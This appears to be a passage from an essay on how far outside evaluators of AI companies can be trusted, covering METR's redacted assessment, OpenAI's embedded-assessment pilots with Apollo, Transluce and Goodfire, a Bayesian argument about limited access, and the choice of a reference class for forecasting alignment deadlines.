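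METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR told readers about the removals and described what it could of the missing evidence, some of which had several plausible interpretations. On those points readers have little more than METR's opinion, so it matters what METR stands to gain or lose.

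METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from their employees, but it uses a large amount of free computing from the companies and needs them to keep giving it access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four companies, METR let any company withdraw without public disclosure. It admits that the need for good relationships affected which removals it contested, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions. METR's donors may push its judgement the other way, since people who think AI is harmless have little reason to fund it.

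OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's, and sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for removals. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full report.

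Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly what limited their work. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has an obvious conflict of interest, though Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence.

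These terms affect good news more than bad. Suppose an evaluator with limited access, who hopes to be invited back, reports a serious problem 40% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. A critical report multiplies the odds of a problem by 8. A reassuring one multiplies them by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, so a reader who thought a problem was 50% likely would still think it 39% likely. Wider access would make a reassuring report stronger evidence, because the evaluator would miss fewer problems.

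### Choosing the reference class

To correct a company's forecast with the record of similar cases, an evaluator has to decide which cases are similar. This is difficult even for bus schemes. Flyvbjerg classes guided buses on wheels as road projects and guided buses on tracks as rail projects. For an even chance of staying within budget, planners add 15% to a road project and 40% to a rail project, so a £100 million scheme becomes £115 million or £140 million. The vehicles do differ, but a promoter would much prefer the road category because it adds less to the budget.

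Flyvbjerg had a long record for each category, which a young field lacks. Its forecasts have to be compared with projects from other fields. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's alignment team said it would solve its problem in four years. One defensible reference class for that forecast is research projects with a published deadline. This class includes the clinical trials in Benjamin and colleagues' study, 13% of which closed on time.

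Another is hard goals in AI, where progress was faster than either group expected on all four of the results in the forecasting tournament. One trend lay behind all four, so they are best counted as a single surprise. Laplace's rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then gives a 67% chance that the next goal will also be reached sooner than expected.

There are good arguments for both choices. Alignment is research, and researchers nearly always finish late. But if AI systems do most of the work, as Leike expects, the pace of alignment research may follow the pace of AI more than the pace at which hospitals recruit patients. However, the tournament's goals were mostly tests with known answers, while the hard part of alignment is work that nobody can easily check. The team's deadline may also be more ambitious than the forecasters' expectations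 were.

Rivals could each name a class before anyone looks up its record, and a forecaster could publish the answer for every defensible class. That would stop people from secretly searching for a convenient class, but members of a field usually know roughly what each record will show. Averaging the classes still requires someone to choose the weights. Giving four-fifths of the weight to the clinical trials produces a 24% chance that the team will finish on time, while giving four-fifths to the AI goals produces 56%. Alignment has no finished projects that could show which weights are better.
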